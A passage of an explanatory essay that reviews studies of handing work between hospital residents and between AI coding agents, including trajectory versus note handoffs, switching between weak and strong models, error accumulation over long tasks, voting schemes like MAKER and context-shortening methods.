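After adjustment for differences between units and periods, residents made 53% more serious errors on the shorter shifts. Landrigan and colleagues had expected the opposite. Tiredness can't easily explain the increase, because the residents slept more and did better on tests of alertness. More frequent handoffs don't explain it well either, because handoffs increased at all six units but errors rose at only three. Two units showed no clear difference in errors, and one had far fewer.

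Workload is a better explanation. With shorter shifts, each resident looked after 31% more patients. Errors rose at the three units where residents already had the most patients and fell at the one where they had the fewest. In the early trial, hospitals had added a fourth resident to each group of three to keep the workload constant. But Landrigan and colleagues call this explanation exploratory. When they adjusted for workload, the estimated effect of shorter shifts ranged from 46% fewer errors to 32% more, depending on the calculation. ROSTERS also did not compare the schedules at a matched budget, since each resident worked about 10% fewer hours and the units did not add enough staff to make up for it.

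All these doctors worked for hours at a time. A 16-hour shift is as long as 96 of Ought's ten-minute turns, and a resident can examine the patient, ask a colleague and come back to the same unit the next day. Shift length also changes how tired doctors are, so none of these trials isolates the effect of a handoff. Handoffs are practical in a hospital because they take up little of a shift. In the I-PASS timings, a spoken session covered about 11 patients at 2.5 minutes each, so receiving the patients and later handing them on would take less than 6% of a 16-hour shift. A doctor with a ten-minute turn would spend all of it taking over four patients.

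## One coding agent taking over from another

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands. It can hand over far more than a hospital resident can, because its trajectory contains every command it ran and every result. Researchers can also copy its half-finished files and start several successors from the same point, changing only what each one is given to read. Two large studies did this in 2026, and their results seem at first to conflict on whether a successor should read the trajectory.

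Both used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. An agent solves a task if the project's code passes hidden tests after the agent's changes.

### Files, notes or the full trajectory

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, had Qwen, a fairly small open model, start 75 tasks that take a person between 15 minutes and four hours. They froze the files at up to three points in each run: after the first edit to the program's code, after the first test result that followed an edit, and after the first edit that followed a failed test. Only 31 runs reached the last point, so there were 181 handoff points in total.

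At each point, a successor got the original task, the frozen files and one of four handoffs:

- nothing else
- the full trajectory up to that point
- free-form notes summarising the trajectory
- structured notes with fixed fields, such as which files had changed, what the last test showed, what was still uncertain and what to do next

The successors were Qwen itself and two other open models of similar size, Gemma and Devstral. Combining the 181 points with four handoffs and three successors gave 2,172 runs. Every successor was instructed to check what it inherited against the files before relying on it. The table gives the share of tasks solved, with the median number of events in brackets. An event is one action by the agent or one result it gets back.

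| Successor | Files alone | Full trajectory | Free-form notes | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4% (99) | 52.5% (41) | 51.4% (53) | 50.8% (55) |
| Gemma | 42.5% (49) | 49.2% (21) | 44.2% (33) | 43.6% (39) |
| Devstral | 34.3% (175) | 49.2% (73) | 43.6% (123) | 44.8% (125) |

Compared with the files alone, the other handoffs cut the median number of events by 20–59% and the number of tokens the successor read by 42–63%. The reductions held when KC and Budathoki repeated 40 of the handoffs three times each, and handing over the trajectory still reduced the number of events when Gemma or Devstral started the tasks instead of Qwen.

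A successor given the trajectory started with a prompt of about 87,000 characters, compared with 10,000 for one given either kind of notes and 7,000 for one given only the files. It still read fewer tokens in total, because a model rereads its whole context every time it acts and this successor acted less often. Successors given notes read about as many tokens as those given the trajectory, or fewer, with Qwen and Gemma, but more with Devstral. These figures exclude the tokens used to write the notes.

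KC and Budathoki call the successor's extra work "handoff debt". When the successor received only the files, this was about as much work as doing the whole task. Qwen needed a median of 99 events to take over a task and 107 to do one from the beginning. For Gemma both figures were 49, and for Devstral they were 175 and 167. The comparison is rough because some tasks supplied more handoff points than others, but it suggests that half-finished code alone saved the next agent almost no effort.

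The handoff made less difference to how many tasks the successors solved. All three solved significantly more with the trajectory than with the files alone. With notes, only Devstral's improvement was clearly more than chance. With the trajectory, Qwen solved 17 tasks that it had failed with the files alone, but it also failed six that it had solved that way.

No format was best on every task. Qwen fixed one fault in Sphinx, a program for writing documentation, only when it had the full trajectory. It fixed another only with the structured notes, which identified the bug, the test to run and the doubtful part of the existing fix. On a third task, in the testing tool pytest, Qwen succeeded with either the trajectory or the free-form notes but failed with the structured notes, which didn't make clear whether the last test had passed.

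### How much of the work was really unfinished

Successors with only the files had the most trouble when the first agent had just reacted to a failed test. They could see that a line had changed, but not which test had failed or why the agent had changed that line. At these points, Devstral solved 19.4% of tasks with the files alone and 38.7% with the trajectory. Qwen solved 35.5% with the files alone and 48.4% with the trajectory. There were only 31 such points, so Devstral's improvement was six more tasks.

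The overall solved rates make takeovers look more successful than they were. At 61 of the 181 handoff points, the frozen files already contained a working solution, and the successor only had to recognise this and leave it alone. At another ten, the first agent had broken something that used to work. At the remaining 110, the task was simply unfinished. The three models completed 13.6–23.6% of these when given only the files, and 23.6–28.2% with the handoff that worked best for each model.

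Free-form notes raised Devstral's total by 17 solved tasks, but 13 of those came from no longer breaking code that already worked, and only three from finishing incomplete work. The full trajectory raised its total by 27, of which 12 came from finishing incomplete work. The notes seem to have helped Devstral recognize when to stop much more than they helped it continue.

The low completion rate can't all be blamed on the handoff. Qwen had not solved these tasks by the time it was interrupted, so they were probably harder than the rest. KC and Budathoki don't report how many of the 110 Qwen would have solved if it had carried on, so we can't separate the effect of the tasks' difficulty from the damage done by changing agents.

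### Switching between a weak and a strong model

People may also switch models during a coding task to save money. They can start with a cheaper model and move to a better one when it gets stuck, or start with the better one and let the cheaper one finish. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) tested both directions with Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Opus 4.7, and with GPT-5.6 Luna and the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.

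For each pair, they ran all 500 tasks with each model alone and with 56 kinds of switch, which combined two directions, seven switching times and four handoffs. This made 58,000 runs in total. They compared the handoffs only on tasks where the starting model was still working at the switching time. The receiving model always got the files as the starting model had left them. It also got the full trajectory, a summary by the starting model, a summary it wrote itself after reading the trajectory, or nothing more.

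Their main measure is quality recovery, the share of the strong model's advantage that a switched run achieves:

quality recovery = 100 × (switched run − weak model) ÷ (strong model − weak model)

Each term is a percentage of tasks solved. If the weak model solves 60% of tasks, the strong one 80% and the switched run 70%, quality recovery is 50%.

| What came with the files | Claude, weak to strong | GPT, weak to strong | Claude, strong to weak | GPT, strong to weak |
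|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trajectory | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
| Summary by the outgoing model | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| Summary by the incoming model | 49% | 40% | 42% | 75% |
| Nothing | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

A strong model that inherited a weak model's full trajectory recovered less than half of the performance gap between them. Dropping the trajectory but keeping the edits raised this to 64% for Claude and 84% for GPT. When a weak model took over from a strong one, dropping the trajectory gave the worst result in both pairs. All four of these differences are statistically clear. Which model wrote the summary made no consistent difference.

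The full trajectory presented the earlier messages as the receiving model's own. To test whether this was the problem, Ganz and colleagues added a message telling Opus that a different model had done the earlier work. Opus then solved 70.5% of tasks, up from 69.3%, but still fewer than with no trajectory.

### Why starting again can beat carrying on

Ganz and colleagues calculated what would happen if the user discarded the weak model's work at the switch, still paying for its steps up to that point but having the strong model start from the original files. The costs below are averages per task, and all but the first two rows include the weak model's share.

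| | Claude: solved | Claude: cost | GPT: solved | GPT: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
| Strong model alone | 79.2% | $0.72 | 83.7% | $0.47 |
| Switch, full trajectory | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Switch, summary by the weak model | 71.8% | $0.75 | 68.8% | $0.27 |
| Switch, edits only | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
| Switch, start again | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |

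For Claude, starting again was cheaper and more successful than continuing with the full trajectory. Haiku had taken about 47 steps by the time of the switch. Opus then took about 27 more, only about four fewer than the 31 it would have needed to do the whole task itself. Each of those 27 steps also cost more than twice as much as usual, because Opus had to reread Haiku's long record every time it acted.

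The GPT pair failed in a different way. Sol took over after Luna had taken about ten steps and finished in about seven more, compared with 17 from scratch, but it solved far fewer tasks than it did alone. When Sol had no trajectory to read, it took about 15 steps after the switch and solved nearly as many tasks as it did alone. Much of the apparent saving in steps therefore came from skipping work that the tasks needed. Sol probably accepted Luna's account of the problem when it would have reached a better one by investigating for itself.

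A strong model that inherited the edits without the trajectory also solved fewer tasks than one that started from the original files, by about seven percentage points for Claude and four for GPT. In the Claude pair, this loss was larger than the three points lost by passing on the trajectory. A wrong fix left in the code can mislead the next model even without the reasoning behind it.

With the full trajectory, both models recovered more of the quality gap when they took over early than when they took over later (57% versus 39% for Opus, and 44% versus 30% for Sol). The case for restarting may not hold for the hardest tasks, which take a person more than an hour. On these, Opus cost less when it continued from a summary or from the edits than when it did the whole task, and it recovered 65–74% of the gap, but each comparison includes only about 24 tasks.

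*AgentRewind* (2026) compared agents that continued after feedback with agents that restarted with lessons from their first attempt. The restarted agents finished more tasks with both models tested, though their partial progress was less consistent.

### Web searches and requirements that arrive late

In a bug-fixing task, the user gives the full request at the start. Ganz and colleagues also tried 535 tasks, such as writing a program or a database query, in which the user reveals the requirements one message at a time. They passed the full conversation to the second model each time. With the Claude pair, a strong model that took over from a weak one now recovered 86% of the gap, while a weak model that took over from a strong one recovered only 31%.

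This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from the bug-fixing results. No model can solve the task until the last requirement arrives, so a strong model that leaves early never sees the full request, and the model that finishes does the decisive part.

The other test used 200 questions that take a long web search to answer. When Sol took over Luna's search, it recovered 95.8% of the gap. Luna's trajectory did little damage here, perhaps because it consisted largely of web pages, which are equally useful whichever model finds them. A wrong theory about a bug can do more damage because the next model may build on it. But taking over Luna's search saved Sol only three steps on average (30.4 more steps, against 33.4 from scratch), and continuing cost more than starting again.

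Luna recovered 56.7% of the gap when it took over from Sol, and kept most of the savings from using a cheap model. Someone wanting to cut the cost of long searches would therefore do better to start with the strong model and then switch to the cheap one.

### Whose reasoning is worth inheriting

KC and Budathoki found that passing on more information helped, and Ganz and colleagues found that it helped or hurt depending on which model handed over to which. The two results are consistent. Qwen, Gemma and Devstral are similar in size, so a successor reading Qwen's trajectory got reasoning about as good as its own and didn't have to repeat it, whereas Opus and Sol got reasoning worse than their own.

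In both studies, a successor that lacked the trajectory often had to repeat earlier work, which KC and Budathoki count as debt. Repeating the work raised Sol's score, because Sol reached better conclusions than Luna had. But it only hurt weak models that took over from strong ones. Without the trajectory, Haiku took 1.6 times as many steps after the switch as it did with a summary, Luna took twice as many, and both solved fewer tasks.

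Passing on more information therefore helps when the sender's reasoning is worth using. Thompson and colleagues found something similar in their sorting experiment, where people learned more from their predecessors when they could see the scores and choose whom to copy. The two agent studies may also have reached different results partly because their methods differed. KC and Budathoki presented the trajectory as a historical record to be checked, while Ganz and colleagues normally passed it on without comment. KC and Budathoki also did not test a large gap in ability, so their results don't show when a trajectory becomes a burden.

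An agent's own reasoning can also stop being worth passing on. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, had single agents rebuild whole programs over many hours. After 8 to 12 hours, when progress had slowed, the researchers continued the work from the same code in two ways. In one, the agent resumed its old conversation, which the software shortened automatically when it grew too long. In the other, the work continued in a series of three-hour sessions, each starting with an empty conversation.

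The fresh sessions were ahead over the first hour in all six comparisons, which covered three programs and two generations of OpenAI's models. In five of the six, the final scores were close. The exception was a program for displaying the differences between files. The resumed agent spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the one open item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed the same tests as before. The fresh sessions read the notes and the manual, checked many features and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour. Both used the same model, so the resumed agent probably did worse because its history kept it on one part of the problem.

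It would help to pass on only the useful parts of a trajectory. The successor could get the results of failed tests, which are facts whoever ran them, without a weak model's explanations of the failures, which may be wrong. Ganz and colleagues leave this kind of selective handoff for future work. It may be hard to do well. *Take It From Here* (2026) tested agents on 37 project takeovers, and agents given a filtered history completed no more of them than agents given the full history. Even when agents received a correct statement of what the project should now do, their changes often failed the tests for the new features.

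### Many handoffs and short turns

Neither study tested a relay, since each run had only one handoff. The tasks in a later collection, *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026), also have only one. Both studies set generous limits on the successors' work. KC and Budathoki allowed successors 500 steps and four hours, and Ganz and colleagues allowed 150 steps for the whole run.

The handoff would probably matter much more under a tight time limit. If each successor had to stop after 50 events, at least half of Qwen's runs with the files alone would have been cut short, since their median was 99 events. More than half of its runs with the trajectory would have fit within the limit. This is only a guess, because an agent that knows its limit might work faster. But *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) reports a similar effect in agents that compress their own history.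 They completed significantly fewer tasks only when steps were limited and recovering lost information used too many of them. KC and Budathoki's small differences in solved rates may therefore understate how much a poor handoff harms an agent with little time.

In a chain of handoffs, the full trajectory also gets longer each time. Ten stretches of work like the ones in KC and Budathoki's study would fill roughly 800,000 characters, and each new agent would have to reread them at every step, so the chain would soon have to use notes instead. In Liu's puzzle worlds, where each agent played one life and left a short note, the strongest chains kept most of what they had but were bad at adding to it. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a rule that was correct in one note was still correct in the next 89% of the time. A missing rule appeared in the next note only 14% of the time, and a wrong one survived 60% of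 the time. A study with one handoff can't detect losses that build up over several.

Frequent handovers can still be worthwhile when everyone knows what the note must contain. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) had a small open model keep the running balance of an account. Some entries cancelled or released another from up to twelve entries back, giving only its reference number. Either a single agent handled every entry in one growing conversation, or a new agent took over after every five entries, starting from a short note with the balance, the amounts on hold and the last twelve entries.

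| Entries | Handoffs in the chain | Lone agent: final balance right | Chain: final balance right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 9 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 19 | 0% | 10% |

The lone agent got worse as its conversation grew. It made a mistake on 2.7% of entries when the conversation was under 2,000 tokens and on 71% when it was over 36,000. Each handoff risked losing information but gave the next agent only a short text to read, and at these lengths the benefit outweighed the loss. Anchan and Sen could predict the chain's success rate to within 9 percentage points from measurements of lone agents and single handoffs. They use "handoff tax" to mean the information lost between two runs of the same model, not the cost of switching models that Ganz and colleagues measured.

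This model is much weaker than current ones, which may be able to handle longer conversations before they need replacing. The task also suits a relay unusually well, because no entry referred back more than twelve places and a note could hold everything the next agent might need. The researchers had specified the note's contents in advance, which nobody can do as completely for an unfinished repair. KC and Budathoki's structured notes come closest to such a complete list, and with them the best of the three successors completed 26.4% of the unfinished tasks.

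## How many steps to give each model

In the takeover experiments, one agent replaced another only once, at a point the researchers had chosen. A longer chain needs a rule for when to switch. Some agents become less reliable the longer they work, so it is a mistake to let those agents work for as long as they can, even though every new agent uses part of its budget getting oriented.

### An agent's half-life

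Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gave a simple account of why agents fail on long tasks. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where the task's length is the time a person would need to do it. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. METR's 50% time horizon would be a half-life, like that of a radioactive material. This would make sense if a long task is a series of small ones and failing any of them means failing the whole task.

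On this account, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time, because an agent with an 80% chance of getting through each of three stretches has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, chance of getting through all three. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had tested by then, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. By the same reasoning, to succeed 99% of the time, an agent would need tasks one seventieth as long as those it completes half the time.

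If the failure rate is constant, replacing an agent partway through a run has little benefit. The new agent would be just as likely to fail in the next minute as the old one, and the handoff might lose information. Splitting the work could still help if someone checks it at each handoff, but replacement alone helps only if the failure rate rises during a run.

Researchers disagree about whether an agent's failure rate stays constant during a task. Some fitted more flexible curves to METR's results and found that the rate falls as a task goes on, and Ord came to agree. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that these curves cannot show whether the rate falls, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. It would complete 47% of one-hour tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks. It would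 seem to become much more reliable after the first hour, even though its failure rate on each kind of task stayed constant.

Repeated runs help separate the two explanations, because two runs of the same task agree more often when the difference lies in the task. Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data and found no clear sign of a falling failure rate for any model. In the earlier of two data releases, the results for the five strongest models suggested that the rate rises over at least part of a task. In the later release, three of five strong models fitted that pattern, but none of ten did when Zhao excluded tasks whose human times were estimated rather than measured. Longer tasks may also be harder per minute for an AI, which would look the same in these data as a rising failure rate within a task. To tell the two apart, researchers would need data on the same task at several lengths.

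### Adding numbers for a hundred turns

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had already done this with a very simple task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The model got a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

All but the two smallest models were almost always right on the first turn, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have about a 50% chance of getting through 69 turns, and one with 99.9% would have the same chance of getting through 693. Accuracy also fell over successive turns when Sinha and colleagues scored each turn separately, counting it as right if the model added the correct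 number to whatever total it had.

The cause could be the growing amount of text the model has to process, or the model's own mistakes in that text. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues gave models an invented history with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured their accuracy on turn 100. When the history had no wrong answers, the largest models were nearly perfect, but the smaller ones still did worse than on turn 1, so length alone does some harm. All of these models, including the largest, did worse as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A language model is trained to continue text in the most likely way, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another one. People, by contrast, got faster with repetition in Cai and colleagues' experiment.

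This is the best argument for replacing an agent early. Removing the earlier turns from the history reduced the problem, and doing that is similar to bringing in a new worker who knows only the current total. Asking the model to check its own answers did not fully solve the problem.

The argument is weaker for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The Qwen3 models with reasoning on kept the same accuracy on turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The software deletes their working from previous turns, and they did not refer to their old answers, so they may effectively have started afresh each turn. Most agents now use reasoning models, but Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in agents on more realistic tests, such as online shopping.

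Models also differ widely in how many steps they can do in a single turn. When Sinha and colleagues gave all the words at once, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Large models that had to answer without reasoning first could add at most six. All of these models are more than a year old, but the spread suggests that no single number of steps will suit every model.

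### A million moves, one call each

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) presents MAKER, a system that takes replacement to its extreme by calling a model for one step and then starting again with an empty context.

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models of the time, working alone, could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), but almost never with many more disks.

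Each call in MAKER receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the position of every disk. It returns one move and the new position. The strategy has two parts:

- If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise.
- Otherwise, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

A model can follow this without knowing whether it is on move 12 or move 900,000. The list of disks on each peg is short and contains everything the next call needs, so the handoff loses no information. Liu's agents had no such list and had to guess which observations would matter later.

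A single wrong move can still ruin the run, so MAKER asks for each move repeatedly until one answer (a move and the resulting position) has k more votes than any other. It throws away any response that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again.

### Why a lead of three votes is enough

Suppose each vote is right with probability p. Assume the worst case, in which all the wrong votes agree with each other. Now take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and the reverse. The result is a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is more likely than its mirror image by a factor of (p ÷ (1 − p))^k, however long it is. Every winning sequence has such a mirror image, so the right answer wins that many times as often as the wrong one. Its chance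 of winning is therefore

p^k ÷ (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

To get through the whole puzzle, the right answer has to win at every step, so this number has to be multiplied by itself 1,048,575 times. With p = 0.998, the results are:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move at each step | Chance of a perfect run | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 500 | practically zero | 1 |
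| 2 | 1 in 249,000 | 1.5% | 2 |
| 3 | 1 in 124 million | 99.2% | 3 |

Requiring a lead of three votes only triples the work, a smaller slowdown than in most of the human experiments. The required lead grows very slowly with the length of the task. For a 95% chance of success at the same accuracy, a million steps need a lead of three and a billion steps need a lead of four. The votes for one step can run at the same time, so voting doesn't have to make the process slower.

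Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated the error rates of several models on a sample of moves. Small models without reasoning made about as few errors as more expensive reasoning models, and error rates did not rise with the number of disks. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini had the lowest projected cost of the commercial models by thousands of dollars, although it had neither the lowest price per token nor the lowest error rate. An open model, gpt-oss-20b, would have been cheaper still, but the service that hosted it was less reliable. With gpt-4.1-mini and a lead of three, MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

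The shortest response in the first round of voting used 256 tokens for a single move. If later votes were no shorter, the models generated at least 800 million tokens over the run.

Meyerson and colleagues ran the puzzle only with one move per call, so their success also doesn't show that this is the best size. By their cost formula, ten moves per call would cost only about 2% more with the same lead, because a model that is right 99.8% of the time gets ten moves in a row right 98% of the time. A thousand moves per call would cost more than seven times as much, since most attempts would contain a mistake. The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout a call, which Sinha and colleagues' results give reason to doubt, and it leaves out the saving from reading the instructions less often.

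### The step that needed 18 votes

The calculation assumes that every step is equally hard and that mistakes on the same step are independent. The second assumption matters more. If the model is usually wrong about a particular step, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win, and one such step in a million would have spoiled the run. Ought's judges had the same weakness because they tended to believe what they read.

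Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 moves. No move was wrong both times. This rules out the model always failing on the same moves, but the test can't detect a few especially error-prone moves. With an error rate of 0.2%, each run would have about 20 mistakes, and independent mistakes would hardly ever coincide.

Some moves in the full run were harder than the rest. On move 10,241, one peg had disk 2 at the top and disk 14 at the bottom. The list showed the bottom disk first, and in some responses the model mistook disk 14 for the top one and proposed moving disk 13 onto it. The correct answer needed 18 votes to win. Luck may have helped, because the wrong responses agreed on the move but not on the resulting position, so MAKER counted them as two different answers.

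Throwing away suspect responses was meant to reduce this kind of repeated mistake. In one long response, the model treated a disk as free to move although another disk lay on top of it. It then found three legal moves instead of one, and repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens. Responses of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long responses were rare, so removing them hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Rejecting badly formatted answers instead of repairing them also reduced that number.

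### What the models did not have to work out

One objection to MAKER is that its models never had to solve the puzzle, because the prompt contained the strategy. Each step also had exactly one right answer, so identical votes were easy to count. A short computer program could have produced all the moves.

Meyerson and colleagues accept most of this. They distinguish insight (finding a plan) from execution (carrying it out), and they set out to study only execution. They note that the models usually suggest this same strategy when asked for one. As for the computer program, they used the puzzle to test whether a system of language models can follow instructions for a million steps, not to get its solution. They also defend requiring a perfect run, because it exposes rare errors that a more forgiving test would hide, and because some safety-critical systems can't tolerate any errors.

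Meyerson and colleagues have taken a first step towards letting models divide the problem. In a small experiment on multiplying large numbers, models proposed ways to split each problem into two simpler ones, and other models voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. But multiplication also has one right answer and well-known ways to break it into steps. Voting can't supply a missing plan or find a bug, two of the problems in Ought's relay, unless most voters already know the answer. Meyerson and colleagues call it an open question which important problems can be broken into steps this small.

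### Calculating when to switch

Most handoffs lose something, so the best turn is usually longer than one step. Anchan and Sen had a chain of agents keep the balance of an account to test a mathematical model of the best turn length. The main quantities are the number of steps each agent takes, the text each step adds to the agent's context, the length of the note the agent leaves and the loss at each boundary. The boundary loss is the extra failure caused by having a note instead of the full history, after allowing for the longer time it takes to read the history.

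Handing off to a fresh agent helps if the failures it avoids by reading less add up, over its whole turn, to more than the loss from the handoff. The advantage at each step can be small if the turn is long enough. If accuracy does not depend on context length, as in the earlier case of a constant failure rate, a handoff never helps.

A simple version of the model gives a formula. Suppose every step an agent takes raises its failure rate on the next step by b. Over a turn of m steps, the average increase is about bm/2. The agent also suffers the boundary loss h once per turn, or h/m per step. Longer turns make the first cost larger and the second smaller. Their sum is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

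m = √(2h/b)

Anchan and Sen illustrate this with invented but plausible figures. A fresh agent fails on about 1% of entries, each further entry adds 0.2 percentage points, and a handoff costs about 2%. For an account with 100 entries, their model gives these results:

| Entries per agent | Handoffs | Chance that all 100 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 5% |
| 2 | 49 | 12% |
| 5 | 19 | 16% |
| 10 | 9 | 12% |
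| 20 | 4 | 5% |
| 50 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.002% |

The best turn length under the formula is about 4.5 entries. Doubling or halving it makes results only moderately worse, so a rough estimate would be good enough in practice.

The model also explains why MAKER could replace its agents after every move. Its handoffs lost nothing, so h was zero and the shortest turn was best. But if even one handoff in a thousand had lost something essential, a million-move run would have failed however well the voting worked.

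For the real experiment, Anchan and Sen chose five entries per agent before measuring anything. They then tested the value of notes directly. After 12 entries, either the same agent continued with its full history or a new agent took over with a note. Agents with the full history failed on 5.2% of the later entries, excluding one kind of entry that depended on the balance already being right. Agents with notes failed on 3.2%, 2.0% or 1.8%, with fewer failures the longer the note. Even agents with a 137-token note failed less often than those with the full history.

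From these measurements, the formula gives a best turn of about five entries. But the boundary loss is so uncertain that the best length could be anywhere from one to about eleven entries, and Anchan and Sen did not try any other turn length. They also predicted that the chain would overtake the lone agent at about ten entries, but the shortest account they tested had 20. Their results support the idea that fresh agents do better on long accounts, but nobody has tested the square-root formula.

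On accounts with 100 entries, the chain also processed less input than the lone agent, about 200,000 tokens compared with two million.

How quickly an agent gets worse also depends on what fills its context. In a separate test, Anchan and Sen gave the same model arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose. It got 5.5% of them wrong with no prose and 6.0% with the most, but the share of responses that left out a required answer line rose from zero to 25.5%. The instruction to include that line came at the very beginning, before the prose, so repeating it might have fixed the omissions without a new agent.

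### Shortening the history

An agent can also continue with a shortened history, which is much like handing the work over to itself. In *Beyond Token Savings*, Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested 65 ways of shortening coding agents' histories, in nearly 35,000 runs with three fairly small open models. The tasks were 100 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified and 40 command-line jobs from Terminal-Bench. Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to varying the per-worker budget directly.

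On 25 of the bug reports, they varied how much history could build up before the software shortened it. When Qwen summarised its history at 10,000 tokens, it solved 50.7% of the tasks. When it waited until 20,000, it solved 62.7%, finished sooner and cost less. Another method, which kept recent steps word for word and summarised the rest in a fixed format, showed a larger difference:

| History allowed before shortening | Tasks Qwen solved |
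|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 50.7% |
| 15,000 tokens | 60.0% |
| 20,000 tokens | 73.3% |

Qwen did better with longer stretches under every method in this comparison, but Devstral solved 72–73% with the second method at all three of its limits. Each figure comes from only 75 runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

The opposite happened with the accounts, where turns of five entries, or about 2,000 tokens, were much better than no handoffs. Anchan and Sen's formula suggests this is because the loss at the boundary is small for an account, which fits in a note, and larger for a half-finished repair. The coding agents also gained little from a shorter context. On the full set of bug reports, the best method for each model beat an untouched history by at most 1.3 percentage points.

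The results also depended on what the software removed. Qwen solved 53.0% of the 100 bug reports with its full history and 53.7% when the software deleted old tool results, such as file contents, but kept the agent's own messages. Deleting those results used 57% as many tokens as keeping the full history. Summarising the whole history used about as many tokens as deleting old results, but Qwen solved 42.0% of the tasks. An agent can reopen a file but can't easily recover its reasons for an earlier decision. Keeping the most recent steps word for word helped all three models on the bug reports.

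Shortening the history very often was risky. When the software deleted old tool results after every step, Qwen and GLM did about as well as with their full histories, but Devstral dropped from 55.7% to 38.7% and took 42% longer. On Terminal-Bench, 11 of the 12 methods reduced Qwen's success rate by 5 to 13 points. Satish and colleagues suspect that in bug-fixing tasks the code preserves much of the work, while command-line jobs depend more on what the agent saw earlier.

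Shorter histories did not always save money either. Providers typically charge about a tenth of the normal price for text the model has already processed in the same order. When the software rewrites the history, the provider charges full price on the next call for everything after the change. On Terminal-Bench, some methods used about a third as many tokens as leaving the history alone but still cost more. Starting a fresh agent from a new note would incur a similar charge each time.

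Limits of 10,000 to 20,000 tokens are also very tight by current standards. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, each fresh session lasted three hours.

### Subagents that return only a result

A main agent can keep its context short by giving part of the work to a subagent, which starts with an empty context and returns only its final answer. Agents usually get specialised knowledge from an agent skill, a set of instructions for a particular kind of job, sometimes with scripts and examples. The main agent normally reads the instructions and does the job in its existing context. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) compared this with having a subagent read the instructions and do the job separately.

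They tested two sets of instructions on 64 long tasks from a collection called SkillsBench. People wrote the first set, which contained useful knowledge but rarely specified what a job needed or what it should produce. With these instructions, the ordinary method matched or beat subagents for every model. An AI system wrote the second set, mostly from records of successful runs. These instructions gave a step-by-step procedure and the expected input and output. In one job, a subagent got a security scanner's report and a rule for which problems to include, and had to return a list of records with eight named fields. With the second set, subagents did better, especially with small models.

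The second set changed two things at once, so the results don't show whether the procedure or the clear input and output mattered more. The instructions also came from successful runs on the same tasks, so much of the hard work of dividing the problem was already done. An agent facing a new problem would have to work out the division itself. Even so, the result agrees with the experience of the player in Ought's relay who made the most progress on specific tasks, such as the primality test.

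For stronger models, such as GPT-5.3 Codex and Kimi K2.6, subagents lowered the peak context (the most text in any one context during a task) on more than 80% of tasks. With subagents, these models also performed better when Piriyakulkij and colleagues filled the main agent's context with descriptions of tools it did not need. But they used substantially more tokens in total, because the main agent had to repeat information that each subagent could not see.

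In a further test with a small Qwen model, the best arrangement mixed the two methods. The main agent read the instructions that only helped it choose between jobs, and subagents did the jobs. Choosing what to do next depends on everything that has happened so far, so an agent that starts with an empty context is poorly suited to it. Piriyakulkij and colleagues did not set or vary the number of steps a subagent could take. Each subagent worked until its job was done, so the length of its turn depended on where the instructions divided the task.

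## One agent or several on the same total budget

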